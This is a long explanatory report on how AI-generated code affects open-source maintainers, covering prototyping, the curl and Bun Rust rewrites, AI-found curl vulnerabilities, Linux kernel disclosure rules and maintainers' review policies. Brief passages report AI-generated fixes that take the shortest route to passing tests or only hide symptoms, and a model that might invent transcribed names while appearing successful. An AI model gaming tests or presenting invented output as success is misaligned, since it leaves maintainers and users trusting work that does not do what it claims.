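Suppose there are 100 projects. Ninety-seven are small, with two reviewers and ten pull requests a week each. Three are large, with 50 reviewers and 100 pull requests a week each. Generated code then adds 30 a week to each of the large projects and none to the small ones:

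| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Increase in all pull requests | 7% |
| Projects with an increase | 3% |
| Reviewers who notice an increase | 44% |

Respondents to a survey of reviewers will mostly come from busy projects, because most reviewers work on those projects. The actual pull request counts are similarly uneven. An extra 520 pull requests a week across 294 projects averages fewer than two per project. But Kibana, a program for displaying data, went from an average of 364 a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025. That rise of 181 equals about a third of the extra pull requests in the whole sample.

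Elastic, the company behind Kibana, pays staff to work on it, and they may have opened many of the additional pull requests. A much smaller increase can be worse for volunteers. If the two people who maintain the family-tree program have five hours a week each and already spend eight of those ten hours on reviews, they don't have time for three extra pull requests that take an hour each.

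## Prototypes and rewrites: what case reports show

The two volunteers behind the family-tree program don't have three hours to review more pull requests, but either of them can still spend a Saturday generating code that nobody else will have to read. Most objections to raw model output don't apply to such code as long as it remains a prototype.

### What a prototype is for

People build prototypes to answer questions, such as whether a program can read scanned parish registers, which of two layouts makes a family chart easier to follow, or whether a cousin who dislikes computers can add a marriage. *Rethinking the UI of GenUI* (2026) cites earlier research in which software teams used prototypes both as early working versions and as something to discuss with colleagues and users.

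A prototype can save a lot of work if the answer is no. Suppose a proper parish-register reader would take 100 hours to build, and the volunteers think there is a 30% chance that a program can read the handwriting well enough. If one of them first spends four hours on a prototype that settles the question, the expected total is 4 + 0.3 × 100 = 34 hours, instead of 100. More generally, a prototype is worth building when

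*c* < (1 − *p*) × *B*

where *c* is the time it takes, *p* is the chance that the idea works and *B* is the time a proper version would take. At a 30% chance, even a 40-hour prototype written by hand would pay off. At 90% the limit drops to ten hours, so only the four-hour version is worthwhile. Cheap code therefore makes it sensible to test ideas that people are already fairly sure about.

The volunteer has little reason to read the code. She plans to delete it, nobody else uses it, and if it crashes, she loses a minute. Its faults may even be useful. If it fails on pages with water stains, she learns that the real feature must handle them.

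She does need to worry about faults that give a wrong answer to her question. A model that can't read the handwriting might invent names, and the demonstration would still look like a success. She can catch this without reading any code by testing a page she has transcribed herself and the agent hasn't seen.

### How "vibe coding" spread

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 for a way of programming in which you "forget that the code even exists". According to *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), the programmer accepts every change without looking at it and pastes error messages back into the model without comment. Karpathy meant this for throwaway prototypes. In a post a year later, which gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026) reproduces, he called his original post a "shower of thoughts throwaway tweet".

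By then people were using the term much more loosely. *Agentic Engineering* (2026) criticizes its use for everything from a weekend hack to disciplined work in which people oversee agents. Karpathy proposed the term "agentic engineering" for the professional kind. Gutowska's *What is agentic engineering?* (2026) defines it as using engineering expertise to direct and oversee agents.

*Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 academic and industry sources. Its basic definition of vibe coding doesn't specify how much the code is reviewed, because the sources disagreed about this. Of the 110 sources that discussed where people use vibe coding or what limits it, 56 described prototypes or other early work and 43 described software in production, with 17 covering both. These are counts of publications, so they don't show how many vibe-coded programs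 are in production.

Startups adopted generated code early. *Software as Content* (2026) cites Jared Friedman of the startup investor Y Combinator as saying that a quarter of the firm's Winter 2025 companies had codebases that were 95% AI-generated. A startup's codebase is often its product, so the founders may not plan to throw the code away, but the figure doesn't show whether they had read it.

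### Where to share a prototype

In *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome*, Sam Saffron, who works on the open-source forum software Discourse, suggests dividing contributors' changes into prototypes and pull requests that are ready for review. A prototype demonstrates an idea. It may lack tests, contain security holes and ignore the project's standards, and its author doesn't vouch for it. A pull request is ready when its author has read every line and run the tests, and is willing to stand behind the code. A model may have written the code in either case. By this standard, code that runs well is still a prototype if its author has tested it but doesn't understand it.

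Saffron advises developers never to send a prototype as a pull request, even as a draft. The developer should put the code on a branch, a separate line of development that leaves the main copy unchanged. They can then post a link, a short video or a few interesting lines of code in the project's forum or issue tracker, and explain that they were exploring an idea with AI. If a prototype arrives as a pull request anyway, Saffron advises maintainers to limit the time they spend on a first look, close the request without guilt and direct the sender to the forum.

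This saves time because maintainers can decide whether they want a feature before anyone reviews code for it. Watching 40 two-minute videos takes 80 minutes, while reviewing 40 pull requests at an hour each takes a working week. The rule depends on contributors being honest about what they have read, and people who send raw model output are the least likely to follow it. But it gives well-meaning newcomers a way to propose an idea and maintainers a polite reason to close submissions that break the rule.

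Saffron also uses prototypes for his own work, often running several throwaway copies of Discourse at once. He finds that a generated attempt shows which parts of a large codebase a change would touch, and that trying a working version reveals problems a written description would miss. He warns companies that a demo can move an idea ahead of others already waiting, and that turning a complex prototype into finished code may take days of engineering.

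### What studies of prototyping have measured

There is much less evidence on prototyping than on ordinary programming, and some of the best comes from a company that sells a prototyping tool. Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) work for Figma, whose software many designers use to draw app screens. For *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, they gave 50 designers and 50 product managers three edits to make to a social media app. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use Figma Make, which produces designs and code from written requests.

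Averaged equally across the three tasks, people who finished took about 20% less time with the tool. The gain varied a lot by task and by job:

| Task | Designers' time with the tool | Product managers' time with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the app to dark colors | 1 min 21 s more (not significant) | 3 min 13 s less (not significant) |
| Add an option to a menu | 1 min 10 s less (not significant) | 4 min 34 s less |
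| Make a comment panel open on a click | 7 min 41 s less | 15 min less |

It is unclear whether designers saved time overall. One of the paper's analyses found a saving of seven and a half minutes that is barely statistically significant, and another found a saving of three minutes that could be due to chance. The tool clearly helped product managers, and it also raised the share of them who finished the comment panel by an estimated 38 percentage points. The time savings include only people who finished, so if the tool let weaker participants finish slowly instead of giving up, the figures understate how much it helped product managers.

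However, everyone in this trial had a picture of the finished design to copy. People usually build a prototype to work out what the result should look like, and the trial didn't test that. A much smaller experiment, *AI Prototyper* (2026), also used set tasks. In 45 minutes, five students with an AI tool finished all 20 of their mobile app screens, while six students without it finished 13 of 24.

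Li, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people in May and June 2025 for *Vibe Coding in Product Teams*. Designers made interactive screens, product managers tried out features, and founders built first versions of mobile apps. Many skipped the usual polished drawings and went straight to clickable prototypes. They trusted the tools for early prototypes but much less for live systems. One product manager liked how a generated interface looked but would not release it to a large audience because nobody had reviewed the code or checked its security.

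Some product owners, who decide what a team should build next, now make clickable prototypes during meetings with customers. *Faster than the Team, Faster than the Customer* (2026) describes how these prototypes help them check whether a process works, whether all the necessary data is available and where to put things on the screen. A customer can notice a missing button much more easily on a clickable page than in a written specification.

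Li and colleagues didn't measure how much time this saved, and people may spend some of the saved time making more versions. One participant described spending a whole day on small changes without liking the result. Another worried that a decent first answer made it tempting to stop exploring, which would defeat the purpose of a prototype meant for comparing designs. Figures on how many prototypes people throw away are also hard to find, although the case for not reading the code depends on people throwing it away.

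### curl in Rust for $8,600

In November 2026, somebody published a much larger demonstration, a generated rewrite of curl in the programming language Rust. The original is written in C, which makes it easy to misuse memory. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Another Rust version, urlx, had appeared a few months earlier.

Stenberg counted 185,000 lines of C in the original and 340,000 lines of Rust in the November rewrite, 84% more. The rewrite's creators claimed they spent $8,600, or less than five cents per line of the original. The work took a little over three weeks.

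This is good evidence that agents can translate a large, mature program quickly and cheaply, at least when they have as much to work from as curl provides. Curl has extensive documentation and thousands of tests, and hundreds of other open-source programs show how to use it. Stenberg also points out that the models had trained on curl's code for years. The agents could convert the code and then keep correcting it until the tests passed. Curl's developers had already spent decades working out with users what it should do, so the agents didn't have to decide that.

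During the same three weeks, curl's developers merged more than 300 commits, including a little over 200 bug fixes and a few fixes for vulnerabilities. Stenberg argues that the rewrite was already behind when it appeared and would fall another 200 fixes behind in a month. The exact gap is uncertain because some of those bugs may not exist in the Rust version, and the translation may have introduced others that nobody has found.

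Stenberg acknowledges that agents could also translate curl's new commits, which average about 11 a day. If a person needs ten minutes to check each translated commit, the checking would take almost 13 hours a week, not counting time spent answering users' questions or fixing bugs that only the rewrite has. Better agents could reduce the checking, but someone would still have to take it on for years. Stenberg hasn't spoken to the people behind the rewrites and doesn't know whether they intend them as more than proofs of concept. If they don't, the rewrites don't need to keep up with curl, because they have already shown that agents could do the work.

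Stenberg estimates that a language like Rust would probably have prevented 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities (17%) confirmed in curl by mid-November. The other 67 came from mistakes that a programmer can also make in Rust. Stenberg has led curl for almost thirty years and openly opposes rewrites, so he isn't neutral, but his objection about upkeep applies even if the code is good.

### Bun, a test that became the product

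*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a generated rewrite of Bun, which runs JavaScript programs much as Node.js does. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, set aside a week to see whether a new Claude model could translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. He didn't expect it to work, but eleven days later the translation passed all of Bun's tests and he merged it. At list prices, using the model would have cost about $165,000. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

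The code was checked far more thoroughly than a weekend prototype. Sumner first spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, and two others, which saw only the change, looked for reasons it was wrong. Another agent then applied the corrections. Sumner read much, but not all, of the code himself, and the test suite ran more than a million individual checks.

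Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known bugs, all of which the team has since fixed. In one case, an agent used a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048 and left a note to replace it later, but nobody did. This cut the number of long file names Bun could track from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed. A temporary value like this is harmless in a prototype, but this one reached users despite the reviewing agents and tests.

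In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely concludes that for such a rewrite a team needs an engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough set of tests, and money to spend without knowing how well the result will work. Bun's team avoided the main problem with the curl rewrite because the Rust code replaced the old version, so the same people maintain it and have no other copy to keep up with. Prisma, which runs customers' programs on the new Bun, found that it behaved better than the previous release but still wrote that the translated code needed review.

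### Faults that a demonstration doesn't reveal

Detailed first-hand accounts of prototypes that failed after release because nobody had read their code are scarce, perhaps because teams have little reason to publish them. *Context Before Code* (Shuvo, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-documented near miss, in which the faults were caught during development. A small team at Tampere University in Finland used generated code to build a service where several organizations could upload documents and ask an AI assistant about them. The service was supposed to prevent each project's users from seeing other projects' data.

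Working versions appeared quickly, but early versions of the code that fetched data often didn't check which project the data belonged to. In simplified form, the generated code made the first of these database requests when it needed the second:

```sql
SELECT * FROM documents WHERE id = 57;
SELECT * FROM documents WHERE id = 57 AND project_id = 3;
```

The first request could let a user of one project read another project's files. A demonstration with only one project in the database would not have revealed this, because both requests would have returned the same document. The team confirmed its fix by creating several organizations and trying to access one from another. Early prototypes also soon became unstable under repeated use because they processed documents while users waited.

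The team had planned from the start to deploy the service and had written down that projects must stay separate. Without that requirement, they might have had no reason to test for separation. Shuvo and colleagues found that generated code usually left out such rules unless the request spelled them out, which matches the poor results on private information in security benchmarks. Their paper is a retrospective account of two systems they built, so it can't show how common the problem is. They don't report that anyone's data leaked.

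### When a prototype stops being one

The parish-register reader was harmless because its author would delete it, nobody relied on it, and any faults would waste only her own time. Those conditions can all change even if nobody edits the code. The change is easy to miss because a generated prototype may look finished on the first afternoon, so its polish is now a poor guide to how much work remains. *Rethinking the UI of GenUI* notes that the usual advice about prototypes dates from a time when a polished look took a lot of work.

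Suppose the volunteer emails her reader program to thirty cousins. When she tried it herself, she noticed if it misread 1847 as 1841, and learned from the mistake. A cousin may copy the wrong year into the family tree. Real users therefore matter once they rely on the program when she isn't there to see what goes wrong. Letting one cousin try it while she watches is still prototyping.

Private data can cause harm before a program has any users. If she tests the program on a public web address with her relatives' real birthdays and home addresses, one missing check can expose that information, and deleting the program afterward won't undo the exposure. She could test most of the same features safely with an invented family.

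A developer who sends the code to the project as a pull request uses other people's review time, even if the program has no users and contains no private data. She should therefore read and test the code first, or share a video instead.

A promise of upkeep is the easiest condition to meet by accident. The volunteer may never say she will maintain the reader, but if the cousins save a year's work in a format that only her prototype can open, deleting the prototype would destroy that work. Telling them by then that it is "just a prototype" won't help much.

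If she wants to keep the feature, she can review the existing code or have an agent write a new version. Starting again used to mean losing weeks of work, which was a strong reason to build on a poor prototype. This code took only four hours, and what she learned is more valuable: stained pages need special handling, some registers give only a year, and living relatives' details must stay hidden. She can include this in the request for the new version, which she should read before the cousins get it.

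## Case histories: curl, the Linux kernel and two smaller projects

The family-tree project is invented, but the maintainers of curl and the Linux kernel have publicly described, month by month, how generated reports and patches changed their work. Such accounts show the order of events and often why one led to the next, which averages over hundreds of projects can hide, but they can't show how common these changes are. curl has roughly thirty billion installations, by Stenberg's estimate, and Linux runs much of the internet, so both attract far more bug hunters than a typical project. Maintainers who have had a quiet year are also less likely to write about it.

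### curl: from invented flaws to real ones

For years curl paid a bounty to people who reported vulnerabilities. A language model could write a convincing report about a flaw that didn't exist, and the sender lost nothing if the team rejected it. By Stenberg's count, the share of valid reports fell from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty. If each report takes an hour to check, the team went from spending about six hours per valid report to spending 20 to 30. The project ended the bounty in January 2026 to remove the incentive to send such reports.

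The reports became much better around March. Better models are a more likely reason than the end of the bounty, because people who wanted only the money should have stopped writing, yet the volume grew. In the autumn Stenberg wrote that curl had received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months, all produced with some help from AI. The end of the bounty may well have discouraged the worst senders, and the two changes came too close together to tell their effects apart in curl's history. Building a reproducer used to be one of the hardest parts of reporting a vulnerability, but according to Stenberg it now takes "just a prompt or two".

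The curl team had been using AI tools itself. By May 2026 these tools had prompted 200 to 300 bug fixes, mainly through scans with AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security, and probably a dozen or more of the findings were vulnerabilities. Stenberg lists several things these tools can do that older analyzers can't. They can compare a comment with the code below it and detect, for example, that a function doesn't reject negative sizes when its comment says it does. They can also draw on information about how other libraries behave and what the specifications of internet protocols require. The tools had found many more mistakes, all of familiar kinds.

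Anthropic's model Mythos had caused alarm in April because the company considered it too good at finding flaws to release. Stenberg signed a contract for access and waited for weeks but never got it. Someone with access ran the scan for him instead, and the results arrived on 6 May. The scan reported five vulnerabilities, of which the team accepted one, with low severity. It also found about twenty ordinary bugs, clearly explained and with hardly any false positives. Stenberg found this useful but concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mostly marketing.

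That was a fair reading of one scan, but it seems less certain after later events. The May report listed no memory-safety vulnerabilities, and in late August Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's new OSS Scanner to find and report a memory fault that Stenberg called one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time.

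The fault occurred when curl uploaded data to a malicious server. The server could cut the transfer short in a way that left curl with the address of memory it had already freed. If curl later downloaded data into that memory, it could treat the attacker's data as its own and run the attacker's code. An attack needed an upload of about 135 kilobytes, knowledge of the victim's system and a particular pattern of memory use, so a crash was much more likely than a takeover. The team rated the severity as high, one step below critical, and shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six to get the fix out. The earlier scan had missed the fault, unless somebody introduced it after May.

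### Why good reports also exhaust a team

An accurate report creates more work for a maintainer than a worthless one, which the maintainer can forget after rejecting it. Suppose ten worthless reports arrive in a week and each takes half an hour to reject, for a total of five hours. If the ten instead include two vulnerabilities, six ordinary bugs and two mistakes, the total is 29 hours, nearly six times as much. This assumes eight hours for each vulnerability, including the fix and the advisory, two hours for each ordinary bug and half an hour for each mistake.

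The actual numbers at curl rose on a similar scale. By early May 2026 the project had published 188 vulnerabilities since 1998, or about seven a year. By mid-November it had confirmed 81 in 2026 alone. In July the project stopped accepting security reports for a time. A pause can give tired people a rest, but the flaws remain in the code, and anyone who finds one can report it later.

The reports were still arriving in October, when Stenberg described the key maintainers as "strained, overloaded and brought to the brink". By then he was using "avalanche" to describe accurate reports rather than invented ones. When some readers told him to ignore anything that involved AI, he answered that a real vulnerability puts users at risk no matter how it was found. Some of the maintainers also sell support for curl, so they have promised paying customers a secure product.

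The project also could not simply stop treating minor flaws as vulnerabilities. Software vulnerabilities get public identification numbers, called CVEs. If curl refuses to issue one for a genuine vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and someone else will issue it. The team can only keep tightening its standard for what counts. An advisory about a sequence of options that no real program is likely to use protects nobody and makes work for everyone who has to act on it.

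From 26 October the project therefore asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in its public issue tracker, and kept the private channel for serious ones. Over the previous few years more than 90% of submissions had been below high severity, so most of the work moved into the open. Outsiders can now argue about a flaw's severity, propose a fix or check whether a fix has missed a similar mistake nearby. Researchers were already using their models to check each fix as soon as curl announced it, and the team prefers to hear about any gaps before the release.

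Handling minor flaws in public also means that attackers learn about them earlier, sometimes weeks before users can install a fix. Stenberg accepts this as unavoidable. He also admits that a report takes as much work in public as in private, so the change helps only if other people take on some of the work. The first big test was the batch of 45 reports from Anthropic's scanner in November, which left the team with 41 real faults to fix.

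curl's experience with AISLE was quite different, even though AISLE sent more. Over about a year its engineers' findings led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other person or group had ever found in curl. Stenberg nevertheless reports only good experiences with them. The company's staff checked what their tools found, and they also wrote several dozen of the commits in curl themselves. A maintainer can cope with many more reports from people who also do some of the repairs. Few of the individuals who run a model on curl for an evening are likely to do that.

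### The Linux kernel's short-lived AI label

Levin, in *[PATCH v2] docs*, drafted rules for AI assistance in the Linux kernel in December 2025, following an agreement at that year's Maintainers Summit. The rules became part of Linux 7.0 in April 2026. *AI Coding Assistants*, in the kernel's documentation, bars agents from adding a sign-off. It requires a person to review all the generated code, make sure that it complies with the kernel's license, sign off and take full responsibility for it.

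The rules also asked contributors to label patches that a model had helped with, in this form:

```text
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

The first item is the model. The other two are conventional programs, one that makes the same edit in many places and one that checks code. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* reports that the original promise was to put something in writing, with no commitment to enforce it.

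By July several developers wanted to change the label or remove it. Christian Brauner, who maintains part of the kernel's file-system code, proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM". He argued that naming the product gave AI companies free advertising and reviewers almost no information. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, put the proposal to a wider group because he was nervous about setting policy without a consensus. He also mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the labels from patches before accepting them.

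Other developers thought the label should describe what the model had done. Konstantin Ryabitsev had set up his agent to add notes such as "design, codegen, tests". In his reply, Brauner (2026) quoted a message with a joking scale that ran from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". "Assisted-by: LLM" would cover both ends of that scale, though the first involves hardly any generated code and the last is raw model output. In an exchange that Stoakes (2026) quoted, Jori Koolstra asked whether a patch would also need the label if Sashiko, the AI system that reviews kernel patches, had commented on it.

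Hellwig (2026) pointed out that contributors who use conventional tools often include the script they ran, which can be very useful. Another developer can rerun the script to check whether it produces the same change, but can't do this with only the name of a language model.

Enforcement was harder than wording. One participant in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, the same July thread, argued that anyone could leave out the label and deny having used a model, and no maintainer could prove otherwise. If reviewers are more suspicious of labeled patches, honest contributors are at a disadvantage and soon learn to leave the label out. The participant would rather let maintainers use their own judgment to put off anything that looks like slop. Layton proposed removing the label because people used it inconsistently, it advertised commercial products, and nobody had explained what the information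 was for.

In October the maintainers agreed to drop the requirement. According to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), they still want to know how a contributor made a patch but prefer to read this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. On 16 October Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) still described the removal as a proposal. The current rules no longer mention the label.

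Moving the information to the cover letter keeps it available to the reviewer, who needs it that week, but usually leaves it out of the kernel's permanent history. A critic objects on the blog LPAR that if serious defects turn up later, it will be hard to tell whether a model wrote the code. This is a real loss for researchers too, since most studies of generated code in repositories depend on labels like this one. But missing labels already weaken those studies, so an unreliable label would have been of limited use to them.

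LPAR also argues that nobody will be able to enforce the kernel's license, the GPL, if nobody records which parts of the code a model produced. The GPL requires companies that distribute the kernel to share their source code. US copyright doesn't cover purely generated material, and applicants for registration have to disclose what a model generated. The argument goes too far for the kernel as a whole, because people wrote most of it before these models existed and the project's history dates every change. It is stronger for new files that a model mostly wrote.

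### Torvalds and the reviewing machines

The dispute over labels overlapped with one over Sashiko. In July some developers objected to having an AI system in the review process at all. Torvalds replied that "Linux is not one of those anti-AI projects" and that AI is a clearly useful tool, according to Ferreira's *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* (2026). Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that by October he was calling a ban on AI "utterly stupid".

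Torvalds also uses the tools himself. According to the LWN report, he ends each session with a cleanup that takes the model a couple of hours. The model checks, for example, that the comments still match the code. The cleanup is similar to the reading and testing that maintainers ask of contributors, but a model does part of it. It also requires more computing than a free account provides, so a volunteer without a paid subscription can't easily do the same.

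In August Jakub Kicinski, who helps maintain the kernel's networking code, announced that support from Meta would pay for several leading models to review each patch. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) explains that comparing several models is meant to weed out problems that one of them has made up. This works best when the models make different mistakes, because if they all misunderstand the same unwritten rule, they may agree on a false complaint. Few small projects can expect a large company to pay for this, so the kernel's experience with AI review may not apply to the family-tree program.

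### What an assistant must do when it finds a bug

When Torvalds complained in May about the flood of reports on the kernel's security list, as GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026) records, he also drew attention to changes in the kernel's documentation. The developers now give AI assistants a detailed procedure for finding and fixing bugs. The current version of the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* sets out these main steps:

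1. Read all the relevant process documents before starting, not just passages that turn up in a search.
2. For any bug that isn't trivial, try to build a reproducer. Stop if the bug no longer looks real.
3. Write a fix, which is compulsory with very few exceptions.
4. Build the kernel with the fix, then confirm that it works with the reproducer or by repeating the whole analysis. Discard a fix that fails and try another.
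5. Save the fix with a detailed explanation and a reference to the change that caused the bug, but without a sign-off.
6. Identify the right maintainers, and admit anything that the assistant couldn't build, test or reproduce.
7. Use the kernel's threat model, its description of which attacks it should withstand, to judge whether the bug is a vulnerability.
8. Leave the result for the person to review. The assistant must never send anything itself.

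The procedure moves work from the maintainer to the person who started the search. If the agent flags a bug that doesn't exist, the attempt to write a reproducer should fail before a maintainer has to read anything.

Requiring a fix is more debatable. The developers reason that an assistant able to find a bug can nearly always fix it, and does so better while its analysis is still in the conversation. At curl, though, the scanner's suggested patches were only sometimes close to what the team needed. An unwanted patch does little harm if the maintainer can ignore it and use the reproducer, but a busy maintainer may accept a patch that only hides the symptom.

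The fourth step is also weak when there is no reproducer, because the assistant may confirm the fix by analyzing the code again and may repeat its first mistake. This is a good reason for the sixth step, where the maintainer learns which fixes nobody has tested.

The seventh step resembles curl's change in October. Ordinary bugs go through the normal patch process, and only vulnerabilities go to the people who handle security. Sorting bugs before reporting them reduces the work for this smaller group.

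### A reviewer steps back as the flood may be easing

The kernel's developers test each new version in a series of release candidates, which should get smaller as fewer problems remain. In August the seventh candidate for Linux 7.2 was still unusually large. Torvalds called this the "new normal" and, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*, attributed it to bugs found by AI reviewers. People were still writing and submitting the patches.

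In November, Torvalds gave two reasons for the size of the second release candidate for Linux 7.4. It included code he had been too busy to add to the first candidate, which was already the largest in the kernel's history, and it had "various AI fixes". Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) also reports that Alexei Starovoitov, the lead developer of BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs safely inside it, had told Torvalds that fixes there were now arriving faster than new bug reports. Torvalds thought most other areas hadn't reached that point, but that the trend might be starting to change.

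A Tom's Hardware headline, *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*, soon presented one of two reasons for a large test release as the main source of progress. "AI fixes" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that a model wrote the fixes or only that it found the bugs.

In the same week, Lorenzo Stoakes, an engineer at Arm and a leading reviewer of the kernel's memory-management code, announced that he would review only the areas he maintains himself, citing the volume of AI-generated patch series. TechPowerUp's *Long-Time Linux Kernel Maintainer Inundated With AI-Generated Submissions Steps Down* reproduces the message, in which he apologizes and hopes to make his inbox "a little more manageable". He told The Register that AI patches had gone from one a week to one a day to half of what he reviewed. He thinks this is only the beginning, according to Tom's Hardware's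 *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*.

Stoakes writes and reviews patches as part of a paid job, so overload isn't confined to volunteers. He hasn't left the kernel, and he called AI only part of the reason he stepped back. But when a reviewer steps back, fewer people are left to review the same patches, which makes it more likely that another will do the same.

Torvalds and Stoakes could both be right, because they were describing different work. Torvalds was comparing bug reports with fixes. Old code contains a limited number of bugs that current models can find, so reports may well decline once developers have fixed most of them, at least until a better model appears. Stoakes was talking about reviewing proposed changes, which have no such limit because a contributor with an agent can always suggest another feature or cleanup.

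Even in BPF, where fixes outpace new reports, the work isn't over. Suppose an area of the kernel has 200 open reports, and each week 50 new ones arrive and developers fix 60. Clearing the backlog will take 20 weeks, and somebody has to review 60 fixes in each of those weeks. If that reviewer gives up after ten weeks, the backlog may start to grow again.

### Two maintainers who drew different lessons

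Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old library that other programs use to display a text terminal. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026), he estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI, and he is grateful for them. Early AI-generated fixes only hid the symptoms of deeper faults. He found some of these in other people's copies of his code, including one where somebody had set an agent to fix every open issue and none of the results was worth merging. Over the past year, the fixes have come much closer to what he wants.

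He used to get bug reports that he might look at if his children went to sleep early. Now the same users often send a detailed patch. Even if he has to rework it, he can see from it that a problem bothered somebody enough to try to fix it, and he finds that a better guide to what matters than his own wish list.

The generated code still tends to take the shortest route to passing a test. De Icaza therefore has Claude and ChatGPT review a patch before he reads it line by line. He finds they routinely catch design faults that would take him hours to trace, though he gives no count of how often they are wrong. He pays for the models, passes their useful comments to the contributor, and repairs the patch himself if the contributor has disappeared. For one library with one experienced maintainer, this is a practical answer to the cost argument. He acknowledges that it is harder to scale to a large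 project with few reviewers.

Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, which programs use to run database queries, and two related projects. *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026) describes long pull requests from newcomers that explain every change to the code but hardly mention the problem they are meant to solve. Some people sent ten or more in a day, and DataFusion's maintainers introduced a limit on open pull requests. When Lamb commented on a patch, he often got what looked like an unedited AI answer within minutes. He learned little from these exchanges and doubts that the contributors did either.

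Lamb used to review newcomers' work first, because the project needed more programmers and teaching was an investment. Now models produce code much faster than the maintainers can review it. While he was helping strangers, regular contributors waited weeks for him, and larger improvements made slow progress. He blames part of the delay on his own habit of starting too many things at once. In future he will give priority to four kinds of pull request:

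- those from people who actually use the software
- those from people who have contributed before
- those that other contributors have already approved
- those from GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable record elsewhere.

Lamb knows that this makes it hard for newcomers to build a record, and trusts that motivated people will manage to. Some will, but a student who doesn't yet use DataFusion at work meets none of the first three conditions when opening a pull request, and perhaps not the fourth. In the survey of reviewers, an active GitHub profile mattered strongly to only 23%, so Lamb relies on it more than most reviewers do.

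The two accounts are from October and November 2026, so better models can't explain why one maintainer is pleased and the other exhausted. The difference more likely comes from who sends the changes. De Icaza assumes that every pull request comes from someone who ran into the problem, which may usually be true for a terminal library used inside other people's programs. Many of the people who write to Lamb seem to have chosen the project first and then looked for something to change. A user can tell whether a fix works in practice and has a reason to keep revising it. Someone who only wanted to contribute has to ask the model whether the fix works and how to revise it, which Lamb could do himself.

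They disagree less than they seem to. De Icaza also gets furious with people who paste a maintainer's comments into a model and send back the answer, even when only a few do it. Neither wants to ban the tools, and both judge a contributor mainly by whether the person understands the problem and will take part in the review.

De Icaza recently offered a small bug fix to Godot, a program for making games, after his team had used the fix in its own product. He disclosed that he had worked with AI, and the project rejected the fix under its strict rules. His team has between 60 and 80 other improvements. It can easily keep them in its own copy of Godot, but nobody else benefits from them there. Godot's volunteers have good reason to protect their time from strangers' unread code. Under Lamb's order of priority, though, de Icaza's fix would have ranked near the top, because it came from a user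 with a long record who had already tried it.

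## What projects' written rules say and whether they work

The rules that kept de Icaza's fix out of Godot are stricter than most. For a September 2026 study, Hora and colleagues collected 281 AI contribution policies, which are projects' written rules on whether and how contributors may use language models. Of these policies, 83.3% permit or encourage generated code and 14.9% forbid it. The researchers found policies in only 245 of the 2,000 most-starred active projects on GitHub, or about 12%.

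### How researchers found and sorted the policies

Hora and colleagues searched three kinds of project files for rules on contributors' use of AI. They found 33 projects with a separate policy file, usually called AI_POLICY.md. Of the 1,428 projects with contribution guidelines, 317 mentioned AI in them, and the researchers read these and found rules for contributors in 228. Of the 775 projects with instruction files for coding agents, 34 had such rules in those files. Removing duplicates left 245 projects, to which the researchers added 36 well-known projects and organizations, including the Linux kernel and LLVM.

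The 12% figure is probably a little low. Python and Godot publish their policies on separate websites, where a search of project files would miss them, and the researchers read agents' instruction files only if they contained the word "policy". *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, lists 72 formal policies among 87 organizations. RedMonk chose major foundations and projects, so its results don't represent ordinary ones.

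Each of the three researchers classified a third of the policies. To check their consistency, two of them independently answered the same six questions about 30 policies and agreed on 162 of the 180 answers. The table shows what the policies allow people to do with AI:

| Use of AI | Permitted or encouraged | Forbidden | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 83.3% | 14.9% | 1.8% |
| Comments and other communication | 14.6% | 27.8% | 57.7% |
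| Bug and security reports | 16.7% | 14.6% | 68.7% |

Many projects that welcome generated code still want to talk to a person. The developers of DuckDB, a database program, may hide comments that they believe a model wrote. This makes sense if reviewers use a contributor's replies to judge whether the person understands the change. Surprisingly, over two-thirds of the policies give no guidance on bug reports, even though models have become very good at finding bugs and the reports take up so much of maintainers' time.

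Permission to use AI for code usually comes with conditions. About 67.3% of all the policies require a high level of human involvement, 48.8% require disclosure and 43.4% hold the contributor accountable for the code. Only three policies accept a low level of involvement, and none states that contributors are free of responsibility for what they submit.

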